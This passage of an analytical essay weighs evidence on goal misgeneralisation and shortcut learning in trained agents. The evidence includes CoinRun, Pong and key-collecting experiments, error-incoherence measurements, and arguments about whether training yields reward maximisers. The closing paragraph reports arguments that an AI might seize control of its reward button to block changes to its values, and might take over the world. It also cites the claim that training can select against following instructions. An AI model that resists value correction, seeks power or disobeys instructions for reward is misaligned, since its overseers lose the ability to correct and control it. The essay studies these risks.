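Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* why that can be worse than a loss of capability. In their example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept accumulating negative reward, although it could observe that reward. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.

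It is less clear that such agents have goals in the sense that the catastrophe arguments require. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. In one of their examples, the language model Gopher was given ten arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but this could equally be called a habit. On their definition, the same behaviour can be described as a misdirected goal or as a locally fitted rule.

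Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict a path τ. One kind assumes an agent trying to reach something, and the other a "device" that follows a fixed policy. If both start out equally likely,

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, while one that failed when the starting point changed scored 0.07. But every possible goal in this test was a square on the grid. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the researchers did not apply it to CoinRun. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which would be a problem for both sides.

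Some behaviour fits a local rule more naturally than a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. A rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" explains this easily, whereas a goal of owning keys explains it only if the agent also mistook the pictures for new keys.

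### Training that optimises the wrong thing

People worried about advanced AI can draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A rule fitted to a flawed training signal shows that training optimises the signal rather than what the designers intended. The pinball agent, for example, was trained on the score and found an excellent way to increase it. On this reading, calling a shortcut well adapted only describes the problem again.

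*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, applies this point to future systems. If a system can sometimes earn more reward by disobeying instructions, training selects against following them. According to the essay, this problem is likely to get worse as companies train on harder tasks, where it is more difficult to reward only the intended behaviour.

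This reading is persuasive about training. But optimising a system for a signal does not necessarily produce one that pursues it, which is Turner's main point. CoinRun's reward was correct and training increased it, yet the finished agent ran past the coin, which shows that even a correct reward may not determine what a system learns. The pinball agent illustrates a different problem, in which the score fails to capture what people meant by playing pinball. Either problem could be dangerous in a powerful system, even if that system does not maximise one goal in every situation.

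### Easier games, lower scores

The ecological reading is more useful if it makes predictions that other accounts do not. If an agent's skill consists of rules fitted to its training environment, its success should depend on whether the cues those rules use stay the same, even when a change makes the game easier. An agent that has a general understanding of the game and tries to maximise its score should do at least as well on an easier version.

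Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered Atari games. Most changes made the games simpler, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Across 17 games, every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered versions than on the originals.

*Pong* is the clearest case. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good cue to the ball's height, and earlier work found that agents use it to position their own paddle. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowers their performance. In one altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which leaves the ball in plain view and removes only its correlation with the opponent's paddle. Fragile vision is therefore a less convincing explanation here than it would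 be for a drop in performance after a change of colours.

The size of the drop depended on the type of agent. An agent with a more elaborate network still beat expert human scores on average in the altered games. Another, which works from a description of the objects on the screen, lost only about 20%. The comparison with people is also uneven. The 128 human participants adapted far better. They had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, while the agents had trained on 200 million frames, or over 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second, but the people already knew how cars and balls behave.

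These results count against the idea that the agents had learned to maximise their scores in general. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the agents were optimising for the wrong goal, since a system could have a fixed aim but only a narrow set of skills for achieving it. The ecological reading also can't predict which cue an agent will use when several work perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape as the classifiers had.

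### Whether local rules survive better training

Small game-playing agents are weak evidence about much more capable systems, especially since varied training can remove a local rule. In one of Shah's games, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

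*The behavioral selection model* generalises this into an objection to the whole inference. It accepts that a patchwork of motives, which it calls a kludge, could earn as much reward as a single overriding motive. But whenever training presents a situation that none of the existing rules covers, a system that knows which actions would earn reward can do better by following a more general motive, so training strengthens that motive. Kludges might still survive because specialised rules are faster, and because developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motive behind it. The hundred BERTs showed a milder form of the same difficulty, though explaining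 their behaviour did not require attributing motives to them.

Another line of evidence for non-maximising systems comes from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias², the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

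Suppose an agent plays one level repeatedly, scoring 1 if it gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't. If it always misses, all of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it misses at random half the time, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested models released in 2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even across attempts at the same task. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less so on the hardest. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

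This weakens some arguments for catastrophe, but shortcuts don't add to the evidence, because a shortcut produces the same mistake repeatedly and so counts as bias. The BERT model that was wrong on every sentence with subject and object swapped was perfectly coherent by this measure. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no serious flaw in the training objective. They worry that the effects of such a flaw, where there is one, would come to dominate the errors as models improve.

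Shortcut evidence therefore bears mainly on the argument that a system trained for reward must end up maximising reward. Grace's outline gives other reasons to expect goal-directed systems, including their economic value, and developers who want such systems can build them on purpose. Turner also expects intelligent agents to optimise for something that accompanied reward in training, such as getting trash put away. In a note to Turner's essay, Pope says that an AI would probably try to control its own reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Such an AI would seek power without seeking reward. *The behavioral selection model* warns that some kludges could lead a system to take over the world if it got the chance, while others might leave it behaving in use much as it did in training.
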